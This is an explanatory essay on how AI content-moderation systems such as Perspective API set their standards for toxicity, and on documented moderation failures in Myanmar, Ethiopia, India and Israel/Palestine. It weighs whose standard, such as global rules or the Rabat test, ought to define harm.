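# Whose baseline defines toxicity, misinformation and polarization when AI moderates speech worldwide

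## What these systems do and where their standards come from

Automated content moderation is the use of software to score, rank, label or remove what people post online. Publishers and platforms turned to it because people post far more than human moderators can read. A toxicity classifier scores text for abuse, hate or rudeness. A news site can use it to hold high-scoring comments for a moderator. A credibility classifier scores claims or news sources for reliability. A platform can use it to move links to poorly rated websites down the feed. A depolarization tool reorders, rewrites or adds content to reduce hostility between groups. For example, a browser extension can move furious posts about the other party to the bottom of a user's timeline.

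Each of these systems applies a standard, its baseline, which has four parts: a written definition of the problem, a stock of labelled examples, a threshold above which the system acts, and an outcome that its owners count as success. People choose all four, and in research on English-language hate speech they do so mostly in the United States and Britain. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages and looked up where the people who posted the tweets lived. It could locate only about 8% of the posts in the English datasets, but among those, the share from American and British users was well above their share of the world's English speakers. Location matters even within one language. The survey gives the example of a short form of "Pakistani" that is neutral in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain.

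Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, has the best-documented baseline. An API lets other programs query a service, so a website can send Perspective a comment and get back a score. Jigsaw published more about its tool than most commercial competitors did about theirs, which is partly why outsiders know so much about the tool's faults.

Suppose a reader in Nairobi comments on an article about a county hospital: "The governor ate the hospital money. He is a thief, and whoever still defends him is a fool." In Kenyan English, "eating" public money means stealing it.

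### The written definition

Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive somebody out of the conversation (Jigsaw, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw wanted to keep harassment from silencing people, and it supported its diagnosis with a survey finding that 27% of American internet users had held back a post after seeing someone else harassed. A post urging readers to boycott one ethnic group's shops does a different kind of harm and can be entirely polite.

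The Nairobi comment is certainly rude, but it is harder to say whether it would drive anyone away, as this definition requires. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, which is awkward for Jigsaw's definition. Some readers leave when a quarrel starts and others come to watch or join in, so whether the same words meet the definition can depend on the audience.

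### The labelled examples and the people behind them

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, not from the published definition, and Perspective's labellers worked from different wording. Their instructions, which Rieder and Skop reproduce, described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Either rudeness or a likely departure was therefore enough, whereas the public definition requires both. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the model learned from labels that do not match the definition its users read. Under the labellers' instructions, "fool" alone is enough to make the Nairobi comment toxic.

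The labellers were crowd-workers, paid by the task through an online platform. In the study that established the method, *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten workers judge whether each of some 116,000 comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack. They used 4,053 workers "whom we know little about", and warned that these workers might see attacks differently from Wikipedia's own community. A related project collected the toxicity labels, and The Lousy Linguist's blog post *Putting the Linguistics into Kaggle Competitions* (2017) examined its demographic file. Of 3,591 raters, 18% were native speakers of English, 65% were men and 54% were under 30. It is therefore too simple to call the labels American, because although the comments were mostly North American and the instructions came from an American company, most of the raters had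 learned English as a second language, and nobody had picked them to represent any particular public.

A classifier's behavior depends on who labeled its training data. Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, trained separate classifiers on different groups' labels for the same Wikipedia comments. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels caught more of the attacks than those trained on non-native speakers' labels. Annotators' age and education also made a difference, but their gender did not. The language comparison used only about 2,500 comments, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence. A separate survey, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, found that the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified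 as LGBTQ+, other things being equal.

A second group of labellers worked as moderators at The New York Times. The newspaper gave Jigsaw 16 million comments that they had handled since 2007, and Jigsaw used these to build further scores, including one for how likely a comment was to be rejected. Rieder and Skop learned in interviews that other news outlets then used that score. This applied one newspaper's idea of a good discussion to sites with different readers.

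Training examples are scarcer in languages other than English. Perspective covers 18 languages. Its South Asian languages are Hindi and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English, usually in Latin script), and it doesn't cover Bengali, Urdu, Tamil, Swahili, Amharic or Hausa. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes 38 million training records, heavily skewed towards English, drawn from comments that client sites had submitted and that were then translated into several languages. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a page that copies Perspective's developer notes, Jigsaw machine-translated labelled English comments where forum data was scarce. Because translated comments still come from English-language arguments, they provide little information about what people in Jakarta or Delhi call each other, or about a verb like "ate".

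According to the same notes, a comment that six of ten raters tag as toxic gets a label of 0.6, and the model learns to predict that fraction for comments it has never seen. It might give the Nairobi comment a score of 0.6, for example.

### The threshold and its errors

Whoever uses the scores must choose a threshold for acting on them. The developer notes suggest that a site with few moderators might publish every comment scoring below 0.9 and hold the rest, while a large publisher might focus its moderators on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model's predictions are uncertain. They advise social scientists to try thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9. The small site would publish the Nairobi comment immediately, the large publisher would have a moderator review it, and a site that deletes everything above 0.5 would remove it. A researcher using a threshold of 0.7 would record it as civil.

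At any threshold, the system will flag some harmless posts (false positives) and fail to flag some harmful ones (misses). Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, and prevalence is the share of all posts that are harmful. The hypothetical counts below show the results of using one classifier in two comment sections. In both, it catches 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags about 2% of the harmless ones.

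| | Heated section | Calm section |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Really toxic (prevalence) | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Toxic and flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Misses | 10 | 2 |
| False positives | 20 | 21 |
| Precision | 40 of 60 (67%) | 8 of 29 (28%) |

The classifier performs equally well in both columns, yet most of what it flags in the calm section is harmless. A precision figure from one site is therefore no guide to another until someone has measured prevalence there. Real prevalence varies more than in this example. Wulczyn and colleagues found attacks in 0.9% of randomly chosen Wikipedia comments, and in 16.9% of comments that blocked users had made around the time of their blocks. They set their threshold at 0.425, where false positives and misses are equal in number, which works well for counting attacks. It suits moderation less well, because 37 of every 100 flagged comments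 were not attacks and the classifier missed 37 of every 100 attacks.

"Really toxic" in the table means that the labellers judged a comment toxic, but labellers disagree. Their agreement beyond chance is usually measured by kappa or alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two people each mark 10 of 100 comments as toxic and only five of their choices coincide, they agree on 90 comments. Two people marking 10 each at random would agree on about 82, so the pair gained 8 of the 18 points available above chance, a kappa of 0.44. The Wikipedia attack labels reached an alpha of 0.45, in line with other studies of the time. At that level of agreement, many of a classifier's "errors" are comments that another ten raters might have labelled the same way the classifier did.

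Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real comment section, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of comments with that score on a given site are toxic. *Toxic Bias* reports that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so the same threshold does not work the same way in every language.

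### The outcome that counts as success

In *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, Jigsaw describes Perspective's achievements by pointing to the New York Times, which tripled the number of articles open to comments. That is a real gain for a publisher short of moderators. But an editor in Nairobi might care more about whether readers can still accuse a governor of theft, or whether a thread about land sets neighbours against each other, and the number of open articles measures neither.

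Engineers usually test a model by measuring how well it agrees with labels they held back from training. Lees and colleagues treated performance on labelled comments from Perspective's own traffic as their most important measure. A high score shows that the model has learned the labelling scheme, but not that the scheme fits the place where the model will run, because any error the labellers shared is also in the test labels.

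Credibility classifiers have the same difficulty, more acutely. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for Perspective, said in a 2023 interview for Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that no machine learning model could recognise accurate information, and that she did not think one possible. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their makers still have to test them against the verdicts of fact-checkers, ratings companies or someone else. Makers of depolarization tools often aim to reduce affective polarization, which is dislike of people on the other political side rather than disagreement over policy. Some tools reward bridging content, meaning posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. Perspective gained experimental bridging scores, and Community Notes, the user-written corrections on the platform X, work on a similar principle.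 These approaches all require someone to have identified the sides.

### From comment sections to a common measure

By February 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021), and Jigsaw later put the figure at almost two billion. Researchers also adopted it because it was free, fast and backed by Google, and once enough studies had used it, new ones needed it for comparison. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or examine it. Of these, 18 were critiques, 83 tested Perspective itself, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate such models. In the last three groups, researchers used its scores as their measurement and so adopted its baseline, often without saying so.

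That baseline spread furthest through language models. Developers at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic used Perspective to test how often their models produced toxic text, Vasserman told Tech Brew, and some developers also removed text it flagged before training. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective wrongly flags a good deal of African-American English and text about gay and transgender people, so a model trained on text filtered this way learns less about those groups. They add that grading the model with Perspective does not reveal this gap.

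Dependence on Jigsaw's model also caused a more practical problem, because Jigsaw retrained it from time to time without letting users stay on an older version. When researchers rescored the same prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the order of a widely used ranking of 37 models changed.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It offers no direct help with moving to another service. After that date, nobody can rerun an old study or check a disputed score. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Successors can be compared with these saved scores, but the archive cannot score new comments.

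### Guard models and policies written as prompts

Some of the alternatives retain the old baseline. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and it covers seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and the company can change the underlying model without changing its name.

A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, is a language model trained to judge whether text is harmful. The operator writes a policy in ordinary words and supplies it as a prompt, the instructions that the model receives along with the text. General-purpose language models can do the same job. This is an improvement for an editor in Nairobi, who no longer has to accept Jigsaw's definition and can write: "Allow harsh criticism of public officials, including accusations of theft. Remove insults aimed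 at other readers."

The attack on the governor stays up under that policy, but the policy does not settle whether the last clause, "Whoever still defends him is a fool", is an insult to other readers or ordinary political talk. The model has to classify it one way or the other, and does so based on training examples that the editor has never seen. If its developers filtered the training text with a tool like Perspective, some of the old labellers' judgments may have shaped what it learned. The editor still has to set a threshold for how confident the model must be before a comment is removed. She also needs comments labelled by Kenyan readers to tell whether the model applies her policy as they would.

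Hartmann and colleagues write that with a guard model, the choice of definition passes to whoever writes the prompt. They add that operators keep track of prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw kept track of its models. If an editor rewrites one sentence of her policy in March, she cannot compare April's removals with February's unless she has kept the old wording and can still run the old model.

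## Documented moderation failures in Myanmar, Ethiopia, India and the Middle East

The Nairobi editor moderates one site and can ask her own readers whether a rule suits them. By 2018 Facebook had more than two billion users and applied one set of rules, the Community Standards, to all of them. A post that may break those rules usually reaches a human reviewer because a classifier flags it or a user reports it. While the post is up, Facebook's ranking system influences how many people see it.

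A dangerous post can stay up and spread for several reasons, and each needs different evidence. Facebook may have no classifier for the language, which the company's records can settle. It may have a bad classifier, which only a test on a labelled sample of local posts can establish. It may employ too few reviewers who can read the posts, and staffing figures give a rough idea of that. Or its ranking may show the post to people who would not otherwise have seen it. Proving that requires comparing what people saw with what they would have seen under a different ranking, and outsiders rarely have the data to do so.

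### Myanmar

Facebook arrived in Myanmar in 2011, and by mid-2018 about 20 million people there used it. Nationalists and the military used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in the west of the country. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh after the army attacked their villages in 2017. Some of the hostile material came from pages that looked like independent news or opinion outlets but covertly carried the military's messages, according to *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), a study Facebook commissioned from the non-profit consultancy BSR.

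Amnesty International reported in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook had a single Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014. Facebook's software also had trouble with Burmese because most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a font that encodes Burmese letters differently from Unicode, the international standard. The same word can therefore reach a classifier as two different strings of characters, and a classifier trained on one may not recognise the other. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, the company's reply to BSR, Warofka (2018) acknowledged that this made both automatic detection and user reporting harder. Rohingya plaintiffs also allege that people could post in Burmese but had to report posts through an English interface.

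In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook itself found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar and learned of the rest mainly through reports. Its own share rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third, when it acted on about 64,000 pieces of content. The rise is good evidence that automatic detection had barely worked before, but the figures don't show how much hate speech Facebook missed, because they leave out every hateful post that nobody removed. If users had posted 100,000 hateful items in that third quarter, Facebook would have acted on 64% of them. If they had posted a million, it would have acted on 6.4%, and the 63% figure would be the same. Distinguishing these cases requires an estimate of prevalence from a random sample of posts, which Warofka does not give.

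Facebook paid for BSR's study, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people there, but they did not audit how completely Facebook carried out its policies. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the law blog Opinio Juris, argued that the study sidestepped difficult questions from the United Nations fact-finding mission, which had reported shortly before. The mission had called Facebook's response to hate speech slow and ineffective and asked for an independent examination of how far posts led to violence.

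The people BSR consulted about Myanmar mostly accepted Facebook's Community Standards and objected to how poorly the company enforced them. An important exception was the policy on misinformation. Facebook usually moved misinformation down the feed, a weak response to a false rumour that could bring a mob onto the street. In July 2018 it began to remove misinformation that could contribute to violence. Interviewees also wanted reviewers to see a whole thread instead of a single comment, and asked Facebook to hire from different communities so that one side's prejudices did not decide the outcome.

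Facebook agreed that it had not done enough before 2018. It hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages, banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, and stopped offering Zawgyi to new users as an interface language. It also began limiting the spread of posts and comments that its software flagged as violent or dehumanising while reviewers checked them.

There is strong evidence that there were too few reviewers. The 13% figure is also evidence of poor automatic detection, but it doesn't show whether a classifier was missing or just bad. The case that ranking contributed to the harm rests more on argument. Amnesty's 2022 report held that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya, and the plaintiffs made a similar case in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. The judges illustrated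 the theory with a user who posts a curry recipe and then an inflammatory lie about the Rohingya. The lie draws angry comments, so Facebook shows it to more people, and the user learns to post more lies. The judges also noted that the algorithm may have been the same everywhere, so the plaintiffs had to say that people in Myanmar were unusually susceptible to it. An organised military campaign might explain the difference equally well, and the same ranking could have made that campaign more effective. BSR said that posts had been linked to violence but that the relationship was "not fully understood".

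No trial has tested these claims. A district court dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs filed it too late. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for what their users publish. All three judges wrote or joined opinions saying that their court had extended that protection too far. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, opposed the request, according to *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026).

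### Ethiopia

In November 2020, civil war broke out between Ethiopia's federal government and forces loyal to the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which governed the Tigray region. In October 2021, Facebook posts gave the name, photograph and workplace of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, and accused him of links to the TPLF. Users called him a snake. Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to hurry. His son, Abrham Meareg, repeatedly reported the posts to Facebook. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him dead. *A Death Sentence for My Father* (Amnesty International, 2023) and *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) give this account.

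A man's name, photograph, workplace and supposed party contain no abusive words for a toxicity classifier to detect. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) use the term "under-protection" for harm that reaches people in forms a system has never learned to recognise. The posts about the professor closely fit this description because the danger lay in who he was, where he lived and what was happening around him.

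Other posts were easier to find, but it was harder to decide whether they broke the rules. In a July 2021 post, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer". Users shared it over 8,000 times, and it was still up in October 2023. Amnesty treats it as typical of the incitement against Tigrayans. But on the face of it, Abiy was writing about an armed force rather than civilians, so two reviewers could disagree about whether the post was hate speech. Meta has also said that it does not want to judge whether politicians' speech is appropriate, and a better classifier would not have changed that policy.

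Amnesty found that Meta could moderate four of the 85 languages spoken in Ethiopia. Meta translated its rules into Amharic only after the murder of the singer Hachalu Hundesa in June 2020 had set off mob violence. In an internal document that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, Meta put Ethiopia at "dire" risk of violence and rated its own capacity to deal with inciting content there at zero out of three. In another, an employee acknowledged a shortage of human reviewers before the 2021 election.

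Many of the reviewers worked in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company. For *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, Hellerstein (2023) interviewed an Ethiopian moderator she calls Wabe. He had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each item, reviewed hundreds in a shift and earned less than two dollars an hour. In January 2022 the system sent him a livestream of a massacre, and he recognised friends among the victims. His supervisor refused him a five-minute break. He and other moderators described post-traumatic stress and thoughts of suicide, and more than 180 moderators sued Meta over their pay, conditions and dismissal. A minute may be enough to recognise a beheading, but not to find out whether a professor in Bahir Dar is in danger. Replacing reviewers with AI, as Meta did in 2026, does not by itself supply the local knowledge needed to judge such cases.

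Meta had access to local knowledge through its "trusted partner" programme, which let selected organisations alert it to dangerous posts. Gelila, who worked for one of them, told Amnesty that Meta was extremely slow and that its standards were far from what was happening on the ground. She faulted the standards themselves as well as their enforcement, unlike the people BSR heard from in Myanmar. Another partner recalled Facebook staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth".

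Amnesty has a stake in the dispute, since Fisseha Tekle, one of the people suing Meta, worked there. But a UN-appointed commission reached a similar conclusion about staffing in 2023, when it found indications that Facebook had responded too slowly, with too few staff and too little language capability. The commission also concluded that online hate had created a climate in which people became targets of violence, and asked for further investigation of how much the posts had contributed. Meta told Amnesty that it disagreed with the organization's findings and could not say more because of the litigation, though it had described its precautions in Ethiopia in an earlier letter. In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, recommended an independent assessment of Facebook's role in the country. Meta promised to study whether this was feasible,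 but by October 2023 Amnesty had seen no sign that the work had begun.

Ranking matters more in this case because the leaked documents deal with it directly. Since the start of 2018 Facebook had ordered its feed by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a measure that favours posts likely to draw comments and other responses, as accusations of treason against a neighbour do. One internal document discusses "soft actions", meaning steps short of removal, for countries in crisis. Its author wrote that Mark Zuckerberg did not want to apply them broadly, and that "We wouldn't launch if there were material trade-offs with MSI". The same document lists Ethiopia among the countries for temporary trials. This is good evidence that Meta knew of the risk and weighed it against engagement, but it does not show how many more people saw the posts about Professor Meareg because of ranking.

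Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society group, petitioned Kenya's High Court in December 2022. According to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024), they argue that Facebook's recommendation systems promoted inciting content and so contributed to killings in Ethiopia. They want changes to the algorithm and a fund for victims, which Amnesty put at $1.6 billion in 2023 and Africanews' *Court allows case of promoting Ethiopia violence against Facebook to proceed* (2025) put at $2.4 billion. Meta replied that a Kenyan court had no power over a company not registered in Kenya. The judges rejected that argument in April 2025, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025), and Gathimba explains that the Nairobi review centre gave them jurisdiction. The next hearing, on 12 November 2026, was to deal with Meta's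 objections to new evidence, and the court had still not considered whether Meta was responsible. Gathimba writes that the 2022 truce in Tigray had collapsed by then.

Of these cases, the professor's death comes closest to a traceable chain from post to killing. Posts identified him, commenters called for haste, his son reported the posts, and men killed him within weeks. It is still an inference that the men acted because of the posts, and a further inference that ranking, rather than acquaintances sharing the posts, brought the posts to them. The failure to act on the son's reports is much better established. No classifier was needed to find those posts, because he had already reported them.

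### India

Facebook has more users in India than in any other country. Haugen's documents, which *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and other outlets reported on in October 2021, included an internal Facebook study of networks that spread anti-Muslim material. Users in those networks compared Muslims to pigs and dogs and circulated false claims about the Quran. The researchers wrote that much of this content was never flagged or acted on because the company lacked classifiers in Hindi and Bengali.

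Facebook replied that it had used hate speech classifiers in Hindi since 2018 and in Bengali since 2020, and had added classifiers for violence and incitement in both languages in 2021. The two accounts are compatible if the early classifiers covered only some kinds of harm or had too few examples to learn from. The documents are evidence of a serious gap in automatic detection, but they do not show how much of it came from missing classifiers and how much from bad ones. A classifier's launch date is little evidence of what it catches without error rates on a labelled sample.

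More than half a billion people speak Hindi, so the shortage is of labelled examples, not of speakers. Many Indians also type Hindi in Latin letters, which remains difficult for newer systems. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages on telling hateful posts from harmless ones that look similar. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but they stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. None of the five was Meta's, so the result cannot establish the timing or cause of the 2021 failures, but it does mean that operators cannot assume a newer model has solved the problem.

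In February 2019 a Facebook researcher opened a test account for an imaginary Indian user and followed whatever the site recommended. Within three weeks the feed was full of nationalist hatred, false reports and pictures of corpses. During those weeks a suicide bomber killed about 40 members of India's security forces in Kashmir, and India came close to war with Pakistan. The researcher did not run a second account with recommendations switched off, so the test cannot separate the effect of recommendations from the effect of the news. Facebook called the test exploratory and said it led to closer analysis of its recommendation systems and to improvements.

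According to the internal study, "political sensitivities" were the reason staff had not proposed banning one large Hindu nationalist organisation. Other documents recorded a surge of inflammatory posts around the Delhi riots of February 2020, in which more than 50 people died. The timing makes a connection plausible, but people also post more about violence while it is happening.

### Israel and Palestine

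In May 2021, during protests in East Jerusalem and fighting in Gaza, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts and restricting their accounts. Meta asked BSR to investigate, and BSR's assessment, published in September 2022, found that Meta had removed too much content in Arabic and too little in Hebrew.

The main technical reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Suppose people write 1,000 hostile posts in each language and readers report 200 of each. If the Arabic classifier catches 80%, reviewers will see at least 800 Arabic posts and only 200 Hebrew ones. That difference can arise without intentional bias, and BSR found none.

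The Arabic classifier was also probably less accurate on the Palestinian dialect than on others. It was trained on reviewers' past decisions, and Meta did not always send Palestinian posts to reviewers who knew the dialect, so reviewers' mistakes could end up in the training data. In one of the worst errors, a contractor's employee copied terms from an American government list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group. Instagram then hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results, although Al-Aqsa is also one of the holiest mosques in Islam and was at the centre of the news at the time.

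Removing more Arabic posts does not by itself prove error. Hamas governed Gaza and was on Meta's list of dangerous organisations, so Palestinians discussing their own politics were more likely to break a rule against praising such groups. The problem is the rule, and better software would only enforce it more thoroughly.

Meta agreed to build a Hebrew classifier and to look at how it assigned Arabic posts to reviewers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta normally hid a comment when its system was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules on hostile speech. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the newspaper reported, Meta lowered this threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. A lower threshold makes a classifier miss fewer violations but wrongly flag more comments, and any weakness it has in the Palestinian dialect affects many more people. The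 newspaper also reported that Meta was not yet using its new Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data.

In March 2024, the Oversight Board criticized Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", which is often translated as "martyr". Speakers of Arabic and several other languages also use it for people who die in political violence or a natural disaster. Meta treated any use of the word for a person on its list of dangerous individuals as praise and removed the post. The Board found that "shaheed" led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. It called the ban too broad and recommended removing such posts only when they also contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, or broke another rule. Meta largely accepted this recommendation in July 2024.

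A classifier that followed the old rule perfectly could still have deleted a news report about a funeral, and it would have scored well when checked against reviewers who followed the same rule. The evidence here points to a bad rule as a separate problem from Meta's lack of a Hebrew classifier, its weak Arabic classifier and its use of reviewers who did not know the dialect. Ranking played little part in either body's findings. Both mainly described harm to speech, as people lost the ability to report and follow events around them. BSR did not try to show that the Hebrew posts Meta missed had caused attacks.

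### Rules in translation

Users have to know the rules before they can follow them or report a breach. Internews, a media development organisation, had two translation experts in each language review Facebook's and YouTube's public rules in Amharic, Arabic, Bengali and Hindi. Its report, *Wait, Who's Timothy McVeigh?*, takes its title from a question several reviewers asked about an example in Facebook's policy. McVeigh, who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995, is little known outside the United States.

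Facebook's English rules prohibit "calls to action" that promote violence. The Arabic version translated "calls" as *almukalamat*, which means telephone calls. An Arabic speaker could conclude that Facebook banned inciting violence by phone and that it listened to private conversations. In Amharic, the hate speech policy promised to protect migrants but called them *met'ē*, a highly pejorative word for outsiders. Politicians used the same word during Ethiopia's conflict when urging people to take up arms to protect their land. Anyone who read the policy closely could have taken it as permission to use the term.

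The Bengali rules followed Indian usage more than Bangladeshi usage and used Hindu terms over Muslim ones, which could suggest that Facebook favoured one community. The Hindi rules used so many English words that people who did not know English struggled to understand them. Facebook had not translated the rules into Oromo or Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray. The experts found the Amharic translation so poor that they needed the English original to understand it, and they suspected machine translation with little human checking.

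Internews did not survey ordinary users or measure whether bad translations led to fewer reports. The concern is still reasonable, because in late 2017 Facebook relied on others to report most of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar. The bad translations were probably the easiest of these failures to prevent, since a fluent reader would have noticed both words within an afternoon.

The table separates what a competent test before deployment could have revealed from what would have escaped it.

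| Case | A test could have caught | A test could not have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Different scores for the same post in Zawgyi and Unicode; too few reviewers for the expected number of posts | The military's hidden control of pages that looked like ordinary news |
| Ethiopia | Languages that nobody could moderate; misses on posts that identify a target without using a slur | Staff failing to act on reports; the decision to leave the prime minister's post up; the effect of ranking during a war |
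| India | Misses in Hindi and Bengali, including Hindi in Latin letters | Reluctance to act against a powerful organisation; the effect of recommendations during a border crisis |
| Israel and Palestine | The missing Hebrew classifier; extra errors in Palestinian Arabic; harmless uses of "shaheed", if Arabic speakers judged the posts themselves and not just whether they matched the rule | A contractor's mistake with a block list; a threshold that Meta lowered in an emergency |
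| Translated rules | "Telephone calls" in Arabic and *met'ē* in Amharic | Whether clearer rules would lead people to report more |

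## Choosing whose standard applies

Nobody can calculate an error rate until somebody decides what counts as a mistake. In February 2025, a Facebook user arguing about Kenyan politics dismissed a politician's statement as meant for "tugeges", from a Kikuyu word for people who gape in confusion. Meta had put the word on its list of ethnic slurs, and its software deleted the comment. Meta's Oversight Board later ruled in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) that the word should not have been on the list.

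Suppose a test set contains 100 comments with this word, of which 70 mock blind party loyalty and 30 insult Kikuyu people for being Kikuyu. A classifier that flags all 100 has a precision of 100% if labellers follow Meta's list, but 30% if they count only the ethnic insults as violations. Anyone validating a system for a new society therefore has to decide whose standard applies before collecting labels. The main options are one global rule, international human rights law, rules written with local communities, and several standards used side by side.

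### One rule for everyone

Meta, X and YouTube apply broadly the same policies everywhere, with exceptions for elections and crises. Company representatives defended this approach in *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit. They argued that a single rule is practical for billions of posts and treats people who post about the same event equally, wherever they live. A single rule also gives a company a reason to refuse when an authoritarian government asks it to silence critics. Moderators said that one policy was easier to learn.

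The most persuasive argument for uniform rules is that a company that rewrites its rules for one government will find it harder to refuse the next. However, the CDT researchers could not say whether uniform rules prevent government interference.

An 18-month study covered four languages with little training data: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua, a group of Indigenous languages of the Andes. It included a survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, interviews with 69 people, including moderators, company staff and content creators, and round tables with 39 language technology experts. Of the survey respondents, 41% said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The share was 58% among Tamil users, 42% among Quechua users, 41% among Maghrebi Arabic users and 22% among Kiswahili users. About two-thirds of the Tamil users who had lost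 content thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions.

Nobody checked the removed posts against the rules, so these figures are not error rates. Because civil society groups distributed the survey, it probably reached people who care about moderation more than most. The interviews are more useful because they reveal gaps in the rules. Tamil users said that platforms left caste-based harassment up because policies written in the United States did not list caste as a protected characteristic. Quechua moderators worked with rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. They left some harmful posts up because the abusive terms had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no written rule.

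The main weakness of a global rule is that particular people wrote it in a particular place, and it covers the harms they knew about. If the rule omits caste abuse, a test based on it would not count missed caste abuse as an error.

Users are also subject to one company's policy changes. Meta rewrote parts of its hate speech policy in January 2025 and added allowances for some speech about gay and transgender people, according to The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board's warning* (2026). Meta's rules also vary partly by market. The company told the Oversight Board that it prohibits slurs everywhere but decides which words are slurs separately for each market (a combination of countries and languages).

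### Human rights law and the Rabat test

A validator can also take the standard from a treaty that most governments have ratified. The Oversight Board, for example, judges Meta's decisions by Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression. Under that article, a restriction must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and be the least intrusive measure that would work. In the "tugeges" case, the Board found Meta's rule clear and its aim legitimate, but the removal unnecessary.

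Article 20 of the same treaty requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, held workshops on this article in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago, and in October 2012 experts meeting in Morocco adopted the Rabat Plan of Action. It appears in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) and includes a six-part test for deciding when such speech should be a crime. A statement must meet all six parts:

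- Context: the social and political situation at the time makes incitement likely.
- Speaker: the person has standing with the audience.
- Intent: the person means to incite, since recklessness is not enough.
- Content and form: the statement is provocative and direct.
- Extent: it is public and reaches many people, who have the means to act on it.
- Likelihood: there is a reasonable probability of action against the group, although no attack has to take place.

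The test asks reviewers to judge the danger a post poses rather than its vocabulary. A list of slurs would not catch the posts about Professor Meareg in Ethiopia, but a reviewer applying the six parts would have to consider the war, his ethnicity and the commenters' calls to act quickly. The standard is also harder to dismiss as American, because about 45 experts from different regions and legal traditions contributed to it.

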